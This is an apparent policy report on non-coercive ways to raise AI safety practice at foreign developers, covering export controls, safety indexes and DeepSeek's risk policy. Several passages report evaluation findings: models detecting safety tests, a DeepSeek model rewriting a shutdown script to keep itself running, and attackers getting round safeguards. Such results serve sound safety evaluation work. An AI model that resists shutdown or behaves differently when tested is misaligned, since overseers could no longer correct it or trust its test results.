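# Non-coercive ways to raise AI safety practice among developers in other countries

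## What counts as non-coercive influence on a foreign developer

Non-coercive influence on AI safety means trying to improve how developers in other countries test, protect and release their AI models, without using sanctions, export bans or threats. Governments, AI companies, research institutes and charities do this by publishing test results, giving away software, training people, writing standards and holding talks, all of which the foreign developer is free to ignore. The most important developers to influence are frontier developers, the companies and laboratories that train general-purpose models near the highest current capability. Many of those outside the United States are Chinese, but Europe, Korea, Japan, India, Singapore and the Gulf states also have developers.

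### Why one country's practice is another country's problem

A model can cause harm outside the country where its developer trained it. This is clearest with open-weight models, because anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters, or weights. In the summer of 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released an open-weight model called Kimi K3. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that its strong coding ability, free weights, low cost and lack of guardrails alarmed national security officials. Uren (2026), in *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks*, cites a joint US and British evaluation that found Kimi K3 roughly level with the best American models of six months earlier. He expects that neither the US nor the Chinese government will be happy once anyone in the world can run a powerful hacking model.

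A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch how people use it, block some of them, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Moonshot cannot do any of that with a copy running on someone else's computer in another country, and that person can retrain the copy until it stops refusing requests. Safety therefore depends almost entirely on what the developer does before it publishes the weights.

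The countries exposed to the risk have no direct say in those decisions. A government makes law for companies on its territory and products sold there. On June 12, 2026, for example, the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to cut off foreign access to two new models, after researchers at Amazon got round the safeguards on one of them and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic switched both models off and then checked how unusual the behaviour was. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. The US government could stop Anthropic in a day, but it had no power to tell Moonshot what to test before a release, even though it could deprive the company of American supplies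 or customers.

That leaves persuasion and help, and there is a precedent for offering both to a rival. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that the safety of AI systems concerns the United States wherever people build them, and compares the situation with the Cold War. At that time, the United States shared the technology for permissive action links, which control the use of nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union because an accidental or rogue Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too.

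### Safety practice and its components

Safety practice is what a developer does to find and reduce serious risks from its models. It has six main components.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example in a cyberattack or in biology. The developer can run it, and so can an outsider such as an AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests advanced models and develops testing methods.

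A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. Some safeguards are part of the model, whose developer trains it to refuse harmful requests. Others operate outside it, such as Anthropic's classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities would be dangerous and what the developer will do when a model reaches them. Its commitments usually have an "if-then" form.

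Staged release means giving a model to selected users first, and to everyone only after further testing. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that one American developer began a staged release in June 2026 at the government's request, starting with a small group of trusted partners.

Disclosure means publishing what the developer tested, what it found and how it responded. Without it, an outsider has to guess at most of the other components.

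Incident reporting means telling a regulator, other developers or the public when a model has caused or nearly caused serious harm. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations then in force required some form of incident reporting, and suggested that American officials could learn from how the schemes had worked.

Some safety measures stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights. A classifier on the developer's servers does not protect a downloaded copy, and trained refusal lasts only until someone trains it away. Evaluation and staged release matter more for an open-weight developer because they come before publication, which cannot be undone.

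### From information to export bans

Ways of influencing a foreign developer differ in what it costs the developer to say no.

| Measure | Example | What the developer loses by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A published method for testing hacking ability | Nothing |
| Help | Free testing software, training, a visit from experts | Nothing |
| Conditional benefit | Research funding or computing time in return for testing | A benefit it did not have before |
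| Market access | A law that admits only models meeting a safety standard | Customers in that country |
| Sanctions and blacklisting | A bar on buying another country's technology | Suppliers, customers or finance it already had |
| Export ban | A ban on selling advanced chips to a whole country | Often there is nothing to refuse: the ban applies whatever the developer does |

A non-coercive channel influences a developer through information, help, example or attraction, and the developer can refuse it without punishment. A measure is coercive if refusal leaves the developer worse off than if nobody had approached it. Information and help are clearly non-coercive by this test, as are most conditional benefits.

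Some conditional benefits are coercive, though, because they only ease a punishment that the same government imposed. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, announced that it would consider licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, subject to security requirements (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). A Chinese laboratory that expected a refusal would see such a licence as a gain, but the licence is scarce because of American controls. If Washington offered it in exchange for better model testing, the offer would therefore be coercive.

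Market-access rules are a borderline case. A country that admits only tested models is setting terms for its own market, the terms bind local firms as well, and a foreign developer who dislikes them can sell elsewhere and carry on as before at home. A newcomer may therefore see the rule as an offer, but a developer that already earns a large part of its revenue in that country may see it as a threat, because it stands to lose that revenue when the law changes. There is still good reason to count these rules as non-coercive, because much of their effect abroad is voluntary. Firms often find it cheaper to follow one strict rule everywhere, a pattern known as the Brussels effect when the rule comes from the European Union. However, a rule drafted to keep out one country's firms amounts to a sanction.

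### The coercive measures of 2026

The United States relied heavily on coercive measures in 2026, mostly against China. Its chip controls apply to whole countries. Washington bans sales of the most advanced American AI chips to China, and on November 16 it moved to stop Chinese firms from getting round the ban by renting computing power from data centres elsewhere. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries must now identify their end users. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need additional licences, which companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The stated purpose is to make it harder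 for firms from countries of concern to train advanced models. The controls do not depend on a developer's safety practice, so a Chinese laboratory that adopted all six components would still be unable to buy the best chips.

Blacklists target individual firms. The Commerce Department's Entity List names companies to which nobody may send controlled American technology without a licence. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that on November 24 the department added a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, and six companies linked to Megaspeed, a data-centre operator the department suspects of diverting chips to China. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies, which shuts firms out of US defence contracts. ABC News' *Pentagon adds tech giant Alibaba, electric car maker BYD*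 (2026) reports that the Pentagon added Alibaba itself in June.

The leading Chinese model developers were mostly threatened with a place on the Entity List rather than put on it. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but that by mid-June the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for Chinese firms that engage in covert, industrial-scale distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of someone else's. His complaint was about theft, but Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) adds that officials had earlier considered listing Chinese laboratories because of the risks from their open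 models, which comes much closer to punishing unsafe practice. American business did not welcome the idea. Many American firms had come to rely on Chinese open-weight models, and Uren describes an open letter supporting open-weight models from a coalition of 76 technology companies.

The June export-control order to Anthropic came as an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular buyers. This one covered every foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown calls it the first time the department has treated access to a model as an export. Anthropic could not check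 nationalities in real time, so it suspended the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users. The government exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restriction on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. The order did not affect any foreign developer's practices. It matters mainly because it shows how quickly a government can cut off access to a model that people abroad have begun to use.

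China may add its own restrictions. In July its officials were discussing export limits or licences for advanced Chinese models, possibly including open-weight ones, according to a summary of a Reuters report by the risk-analysis firm RANE. If Beijing went ahead, fewer dangerous weights might reach foreign computers, but crediting that to a foreign safety programme would be a mistake.

All this affects how foreign developers see friendlier offers. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that after Presidents Trump and Xi met in May 2026, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors, and China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for an intergovernmental dialogue. Two months later, Bessent was threatening sanctions. A Chinese developer invited by Americans to compare testing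 methods may reasonably wonder what would happen if it refused, or what its answers might later be used to justify. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) warns of the temptation to turn safety standards into weapons when trust is low.

### What has to happen for practice to change

If a developer can refuse an offer without being punished, the offer has to succeed on its merits, and it can fail at any of five steps. The developer must learn of a practice, be able to carry it out, have a reason to, do it, and keep doing it. For example, a laboratory that publishes open weights and has never tested its models for hacking ability before release might not know about such tests, might be unable to run them, or might have no reason to.

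Somebody at the laboratory first has to learn that such tests exist and what other developers do with the results. The laboratory then needs skilled staff, software and computing power to run them. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams, and few smaller developers could spare as many. Computing power is also scarce. Uren quotes two journalists who toured Chinese laboratories in May 2026, and almost every researcher they talked to said there was not enough of it. Testing and training use the same chips, so export controls may well weaken safety practice at the laboratories they slow down, though nobody seems to have measured this.

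Giving foreign developers a reason to adopt safeguards is often harder than giving them the knowledge to do so. Safeguards annoy paying users, and Anthropic concedes that its improved classifier flags more harmless requests in routine coding work. Developers need an incentive that outweighs this, such as customers who ask for test results, a reputation among other researchers, or a domestic regulator. Uren expects China to regulate because he thinks people will use very capable open models for hacking, some of the hacking will embarrass the Communist Party, and the party will not tolerate the risk. He wants the United States to talk to Chinese regulators before they write the rules.

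Even a laboratory with the knowledge, means and motive to run the test may skip it when a launch date is close. A laboratory that runs it once may drop it for the next model, after the engineer who cared about it has left or a competitor has released a model without testing.

An effort must succeed at all five links, so moderate odds at each one multiply into poor odds overall. If it has an 80 per cent chance at each link, given success at the earlier ones, it gets through all five about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Extra effort helps most at the weakest link. For example, more information won't help if a laboratory already knows what to do but sees no reason to do it.

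The available channels affect different steps in a developer's adoption of a safety practice. Scientific exchange mainly helps developers learn about the practice, as do Track II dialogues, which are regular talks between experts from different countries who do not formally represent their governments. Free tools improve developers' ability to carry it out, since a laboratory that downloads a working test does not have to build one. The movement of people also improves ability by spreading tacit knowledge, which cannot be fully written down and passes between people who work together. Published tests of foreign models mainly give developers a reason to adopt a practice, because customers and regulators also read the results. Standards that spread through trade give them a reason too, because sales can depend on meeting the standards. Peer review, in which practitioners inspect each other's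 work and return later to check what changed, does the most to help a practice last. None of these channels acts directly on the decision to adopt a practice, which stays with the developer.

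## Finding out what foreign developers do now

Anyone who wants to improve a foreign developer's safety practice first has to find out what the developer already does, because that determines which kind of help is useful. They also need a baseline, a dated record of that practice from before the effort began, to tell later whether anything changed.

The best evidence would come from inside the company, but few outsiders get access. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, got it in the first half of 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models, and to non-public information, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which are all American. An outsider studying a developer in another country usually has to rely on what the company promises, what it publishes about its tests, and how its models behave when others test them.

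### Promises, publications and test results

Developers' promises are the easiest evidence to collect, but also the weakest. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies, including some Chinese ones, pledged to write safety frameworks for severe risks. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese signatories had done so by October 2025, although compliance was patchy everywhere. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that at least 12 companies had safety frameworks, more than double the number a year earlier, but these frameworks describe what companies intend to do. Companies also take promises back. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold.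 Promises can also understate what a laboratory does, since it may run tests it never committed to.

Published test results are better evidence, but Chinese developers publish few of them. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that 31 of these models had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the specific model, and only nine had one by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

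The companies could have tested in private. The count also goes back to 2021, and many of the 857 models were probably too weak to do serious harm, so the share for the strongest recent models could be quite different. Some testing also happens through the state. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, invites companies to register for safety assessments, according to the newsletter ChinAI. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT extended its own safety benchmark to frontier risks in February 2026. A company that took part might have results that it never put on its website. Published results can also make a developer look safer than it is, because the developer chooses which tests to run and which results to show.

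Outside tests of a model's behaviour avoid that problem, but models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months, and that the reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Pro described a test scenario as probably fictional. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, adds that the research came from a laboratory called Neo Research, which found the same in Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. A model that detects a test may behave better in it than it would in use. This matters for a baseline, because a new model that scores better than the old one may be safer or may only be better at detecting the test.

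A model can also do well on a safety test because it isn't capable enough to be dangerous. A model that can't plan a cyberattack poses no risk of that kind, however careless its developer is, but the developer's next model may be able to plan one.

### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison across countries is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the institute publishes twice a year. For the summer edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies until June 3, 2026, using public documents, press reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averaged the reviewers' scores within each area, and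 averaged the results across areas.

The table shows the overall results next to those in the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). It also gives the summer grades in two areas. "Risk assessment" covers a company's testing for dangerous capabilities, and "current harms" mostly covers how its models and safeguards perform.

| Company | Home | December 2025 | July 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Answered summer survey |
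|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | US | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | F | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F | C- | No |
| xAI | US | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D- | F | No |
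| DeepSeek | China | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | France | Not included | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

The three Chinese companies fell from an average of 1.04 to 0.74. Some of that may be because the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and because two reviewers left the panel and one joined. But a stricter panel should have marked everyone down, and the top three companies hardly moved while Meta went up. So the drops of about half a point at DeepSeek and xAI probably reflect something real, if only that they disclosed less than the reviewers had come to expect. The letter grades deserve less attention than the numerical scores, because a difference of 0.03 points was enough to lower OpenAI's grade.

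Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got an F for risk assessment but a C- for current harms, just below the C that OpenAI and Google DeepMind got and better than Meta's grade. Their models behaved about as well as some American ones on the available benchmarks, but the reviewers saw almost no evidence of how the companies test for dangerous capabilities. This suggests that the companies are far behind in disclosure and that nobody outside knows how far behind they are in testing. The overall grade alone would make them look far behind in everything.

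The survey may distort the ranking further. In both editions, the five companies that answered it took the top five places. Meta started answering and rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI stopped and fell from fourth to seventh. Answering is itself one of the 37 indicators and lets a company fill gaps in the public record, so a foreign developer that ignores a questionnaire from an American charity will tend to look worse than it is. Companies with more to show also have more reason to reply, and two editions are not enough to separate these explanations for the higher rankings.

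Language may have a similar effect. A company that explains its testing only in Chinese has to rely on the institute's staff to find the document and on a mostly Western panel to understand it. The institute tries to correct for this by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, and one of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, runs a safety institute in Beijing. The December reviewers praised Chinese companies for practices that domestic rules require, such as labelling AI content and reporting incidents. But in July the institute gave Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek the same three recommendations, word for word, which suggests that the reviewers knew little about how the companies differ.

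The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and assumes that official reports are true. It is not a neutral party. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk. One of its indicators records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which measures agreement with a political position more than safety practice.

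The companies' own answers fill a few of the gaps. Z.ai, the only Chinese company to reply, told the institute in 2025 that outside evaluators may publish their findings on its models uncensored, and that it was willing to defer to external authorities in an emergency. The summer reviewers criticized deference to government as a strategy for very advanced systems, calling it "complete passivity". Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also deny American allegations that they have military ties.

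The last problem is that the Index leaves out major developers. *Red Lines* (2026), a study of Chinese AI as a threat to American security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems, but the Index includes only three. It omits Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 caused the alarm of summer 2026.

### Concordia AI's risk monitor

The Index uses benchmark results from other organisations, while Concordia AI, a Chinese safety research and consulting organisation, runs its own tests. At its launch in 2025, Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covered models from 15 developers worldwide and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of human control over a model.

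*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes how the monitoring scores each model. The Capability Score measures what the model can do, using benchmarks such as CyBench, a set of hacking exercises. The Safety Score measures whether the model refuses harmful requests, resists attempts to get round its refusals, and answers honestly. Honesty serves as a proxy for loss-of-control risk, on the theory that a dishonest model may also mislead people about its abilities and intentions. The Risk Index for each area reflects both scores and is highest for models that are very capable and poorly protected.

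This makes the Risk Index a bad measure of safety practice on its own. If a developer's new model is much better at hacking but refuses as often as the old one, its index goes up even though the developer's safeguards haven't changed. Something like this happened in the first edition, where the highest index rose over a year by 31 per cent for cyberattack, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were far more capable than other models and about equally safe. The index measures how much danger there is, so the Safety Score is a better guide to whether a developer's practice has improved.

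The first edition also showed how much Chinese developers differ. The risk indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen models and MiniMax rose early and then fell in cyberattack, biology and chemistry, while the biology index for Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply. A single baseline for "Chinese AI" would have hidden these differences. Models from other countries had weak safeguards too. On one biological benchmark, only 15 per cent of all the models refused more than 80 per cent of harmful requests.

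Concordia's first-quarter report, published in May 2026, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. This difference makes sense, because a developer can train its model to refuse more requests or put a filter in front of it, and regulators and customers notice the result. There is no comparably routine fix for a model that deceives its operators. The next finding, in August, was that the risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, carried both findings.

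The August jump is harder to interpret. Concordia had launched version 2.0 of the platform on July 19, so part of the rise may come from new tests. Growing capability would also push the indices up, even if every developer had kept its safeguards the same. The jump is a good reason to worry about the models, but weak evidence that their developers had become more careless.

Concordia also publishes an annual survey, *State of AI Safety in China*, whose 2026 edition came out on July 14. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia's count of Chinese papers on frontier safety rose from about 36 in June 2025 to 57 in April 2026. The research groups are concentrated in universities, however, so the increase shows that developers have more people to hire or consult, but it is very weak evidence of what developers do. SemiAnalysis's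 figure of 31 releases out of 857 is more informative about their practice.

Concordia's newsletter is more useful than any index for following recent changes at particular companies. In the autumn of 2026 it covered three developments that came too late for the summer Index: a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, and limits on offensive hacking in Moonshot's Kimi.

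### Developers outside the United States and China

Mistral, the leading European developer, came last in the Index. The institute found no full safety framework and poor results on safety benchmarks, and criticized Mistral's leaders for playing down the risks of frontier models and sometimes dismissing them. Mistral did not answer the survey, and this was its first appearance in the Index, so there is no trend. Its low score is a reason not to infer a company's practice from its country's laws, since the European Union regulates AI safety more than most.

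There is much less evidence on developers elsewhere. The institute picks companies mainly by how well their models rank and adds at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. All the Asian ones are Chinese. SemiAnalysis looked only at Chinese companies and METR only at American ones. Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates have published safety frameworks, so outsiders can at least read their promises. Even that is harder for Japanese and Indian developers. Nobody seems to measure regularly what developers in Korea, Japan, India or the Gulf publish about their tests, or how their models behave in dangerous-capability evaluations.

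This gap would be easy to narrow. Many of the benchmarks that Concordia uses are public, and anyone with computing power can run them on an open-weight model from Seoul or Abu Dhabi. The US and British AI safety institutes already test some Chinese models. A charity that plans to work with, say, an Indian laboratory should expect to run such tests itself before it starts.

### A baseline for DeepSeek

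DeepSeek is a good worked example because new evidence of every kind appeared within two weeks. Concordia published tests of one of DeepSeek's models on November 26, 2026, and DeepSeek published a risk policy on December 3.

DeepSeek's policy separates the decision to offer a model online from the decision to publish its weights, which open-weight developers often make together. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the procedure is to compare each new model with the strongest downloadable model and the leading closed models in four areas: cyberattack, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

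- L1: the model is weaker than the best downloadable one. DeepSeek may publish the weights under its standard procedures.
- L2: the model matches or beats the best downloadable one but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse whether it comes near certain red lines, reduce the risks, test the model without its guardrails, consider a phased rollout, and get the approval of an ethics committee.
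- L3: the model matches or beats the leading closed ones in any area. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if the analysis shows a documented margin of safety, and the committee must again approve.

The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as safety, legal, models and product, and can invite outside experts (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). Liu doubts that companies will follow such rules when safety conflicts with profit. This doubt is fair, because most of the people who would have to delay a launch are employed by the company that wants to go ahead with it.

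Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the model was substantially safer than its predecessor and, with guardrails on, did as well as comparable open-weight models or better. It rewrote a shutdown script to keep itself running in 40 per cent of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12 per cent with them. Attackers who adapted to the model's defences cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails restored between 18 and 47 points. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had similarly reported in October that a DeepSeek model had stronger controls than before but could still disable software meant to shut it down.

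DeepSeek commissioned and paid for Concordia's tests, and its policy refers to red lines from a framework that Concordia wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so the two organisations are fairly close. But Concordia says that DeepSeek had no power to revise or veto the findings, and the shutdown result is unflattering to DeepSeek. A bigger worry is that the model often recognised the shutdown benchmark as a test, so the rate in ordinary use could be well above or below 40 per cent.

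The table below scores this evidence as of December 5, 2026. A 2 means clear and specific evidence of good practice, and a 1 means partial evidence. A 0 means a search found no evidence, which does not prove that DeepSeek does nothing. A dash means tests of the model cannot show whether DeepSeek follows the practice.

| Component | Promises | Publications | Behaviour under test |
|---|---|---|---|
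| Dangerous-capability evaluation | 2: tests in four areas, without guardrails, before it publishes weights | 1: Concordia's commissioned report on one model | – |
| Safeguards | 1: explicit duty to reduce risks from L2 upwards | 1: results with and without guardrails | 1: good behind guardrails, weak against determined attackers |
| Safety framework | 1: three tiers, but expert judgement in place of numerical limits | 1: a 12-page summary, no decisions under it yet | – |
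| Staged release | 1: must consider it for L2 models | 0 | – |
| Disclosure | 1: model cards will list the risks tested and the reasons for release | 1: allowed Concordia to publish, ignored the Index survey | – |
| Incident reporting | 0 | 0 | – |

The scores are judgements, so it would help to have a second person fill in the table separately and compare the two. The last column is nearly empty because testing a model shows how well its safeguards hold up, but not whether the developer ran its own tests or whether anyone there could have stopped the release. More outside testing would therefore make the scores in only one row more precise. The zeros for incident reporting may be misleading, since RAND found that Chinese regulations require some reporting, and a regulator may hold reports that the public never sees.

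Comparing the promises with the test results shows a weakness in the policy. Concordia found V4 Pro less capable than the strongest open-weight models in every area it tested. The new rules would therefore probably class it as L1, so DeepSeek could publish it under its standard procedures despite the shutdown result. The L1 limit also rises whenever a competitor publishes the weights of a more dangerous model, so DeepSeek's next model can be more dangerous too and still count as L1. A foreign expert who wanted to suggest one improvement could reasonably propose a fixed limit.

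The date on the table matters as much as the scores. In July the Future of Life Institute reported that DeepSeek had no published framework, so a table made then would have had zeros in most of the promises column. A foreign programme that started in September and used the summer Index as its baseline could easily have claimed the December policy as its own success.

The remaining zeros are the easiest cells to check, because somebody could ask the developer. DeepSeek did not answer the last two editions of the institute's survey, but it hired Concordia to test its model and let Concordia publish an embarrassing result. An organisation that DeepSeek already works with would probably get a better answer.

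## Deciding what to share with a rival, and how much contact it takes

Once a baseline shows what a foreign developer lacks, others must still decide whether to supply it. DeepSeek's risk policy, for example, sets no fixed danger limit, and one of its models sometimes resists shutdown in tests. An American laboratory could offer to help with both, but it should first consider whether sharing would strengthen a rival or expose its own secrets. It should also consider whether DeepSeek could use what it received, or whether the technique depends on tacit knowledge, which passes only between people who work together.

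Material that is easy to send can be unsafe to share, and material that is safe to share can be hard to put to use. A file of test questions about dangerous biology takes seconds to send but could help someone do harm. A method for monitoring AI agents may be safe to share but go unused because the recipients don't know how to run it.

### Which kinds of safety work are risky to share

A good place to start on the risks is *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025). The 22 authors, none of them at a Chinese institution, list four things that could go wrong when rivals work together on safety:

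- The work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, because some methods that make models safer also make them more useful.
- It could help the rival more than the giver, and so shrink the giver's lead.
- It could reveal secrets outside AI. Two countries that study how AI might attack their computer networks, for instance, may have to describe those networks to each other.
- It could give a hostile partner an opening, such as a chance to hide a backdoor in shared software.

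They then consider four areas of work in the light of these risks.

| Area | Example | Main worry | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Checking how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about hardware and security, or a partner builds in a way to cheat | Check only agreed facts, and develop the tools in the open |
| Protocols | Safety frameworks, a common definition of an AI incident | Governments bend standards to suit their own firms | Stick to what both sides already know |
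| Infrastructure | Shared computers, software for running tests | A partner uses it to build more capable models, or tampers with it | Share testing software before computing power |
| Evaluations | Tests of hacking ability | The tests reveal how to bring out dangerous abilities | Choose less sensitive subjects, such as false or biased answers |

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols the easier areas. Verification usually confirms or refutes an existing claim, so the two sides can agree in advance on what the checker may see. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory using only certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Protocols mostly write down existing knowledge, and drafting one doesn't require access to a partner's models.

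Infrastructure is harder to share because a computing cluster that can run a large safety experiment can also train a more dangerous model. Evaluations are harder to share because a good test has to measure the most a model can do, and the techniques that bring out its best performance also improve it. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A numerical score for a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a target.

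This ranking covers only risk, because Bucknall and colleagues did not try to compare the benefits of the four areas. Protocols may be easy to share partly because they commit developers to little. A developer can adopt a safety framework and still base its danger limit on what its competitors have released, as DeepSeek did. Much of verification does not work yet. Mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification, for example, cannot yet handle large language models used in open-ended ways, so rivals can safely research such proofs together but have little to give a developer.

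Items in the same area can also differ greatly in how risky they are to share. A benchmark for biased answers and a test of bioweapons knowledge are both evaluations, but hardly anyone would object to sharing the benchmark. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by scientists from several countries, reflects this. It cites Bucknall and colleagues, yet lists some risk evaluations, along with verification and risk-management standards, among the areas where rivals can cooperate at little risk. Screening each item therefore makes more sense than ruling a whole area in or out.

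### Sharing procedures instead of techniques

RAND gave simpler advice in January 2025. It recommended that the United States avoid technical cooperation with China for now and talk about risk management and incident reporting instead, because safety techniques often have a second use. Training a model on human ratings can make it refuse dangerous requests, but it can also make it repeat Communist Party ideology. Developers can use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. Research into how models work internally, mostly done for safety, has in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs. These are particularly useful to Chinese laboratories, which have trouble buying the best chips.

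The topics that RAND preferred include risk-management frameworks, "red lines" for dangerous abilities, and how to run an AI safety institute. In September 2026 the two governments took up one such topic. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A warning about an incident need not explain how a model works, so neither side reveals much. But somebody has to decide what counts as an incident, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel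 or what would happen after an alert.

RAND's line between technical and procedural material is easy for an official to apply, but it puts some items on the wrong side. A list of harmful requests that a model should refuse is technical, yet nearly harmless to share. An incident report counts as procedural, but a full one might explain exactly how an attacker got past a safeguard.

Another objection is that withholding a technique achieves little, because China's researchers will discover most of it themselves. RAND replies that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. That may be true for a technique that makes models much more capable, but the delay also applies to the safety benefit. If Chinese developers would need six months to work out a better safeguard, keeping it secret means six more months of less protected models, many of which anyone in the world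 can download. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even research by one country could make every country's practices safer, since no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of a superintelligent system.

Another worry is that safety technology encourages its users to take more risks. RAND compares it to seatbelts and brakes, which may let a driver go faster. American officials feared that if Pakistan had better control over nuclear launches, it would keep its weapons at higher readiness and the overall danger would grow.

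Whether a shared safeguard raises total risk depends on how much the recipient's behaviour changes. Total risk is roughly the amount of use multiplied by the chance of an accident each time. If a safeguard halves that chance, use has to more than double before total risk rises, and if it cuts the chance by 80 per cent, use has to rise more than fivefold. A country that moves its weapons from storage to permanent alert could well exceed that. An AI company that gets a better monitoring system might likewise let AI agents run equipment it would otherwise have kept off limits to them. The worry applies mainly to cautious recipients, because a developer that was already going to publish a powerful model without guardrails can't become much less cautious.

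### Why complex technology needs contact

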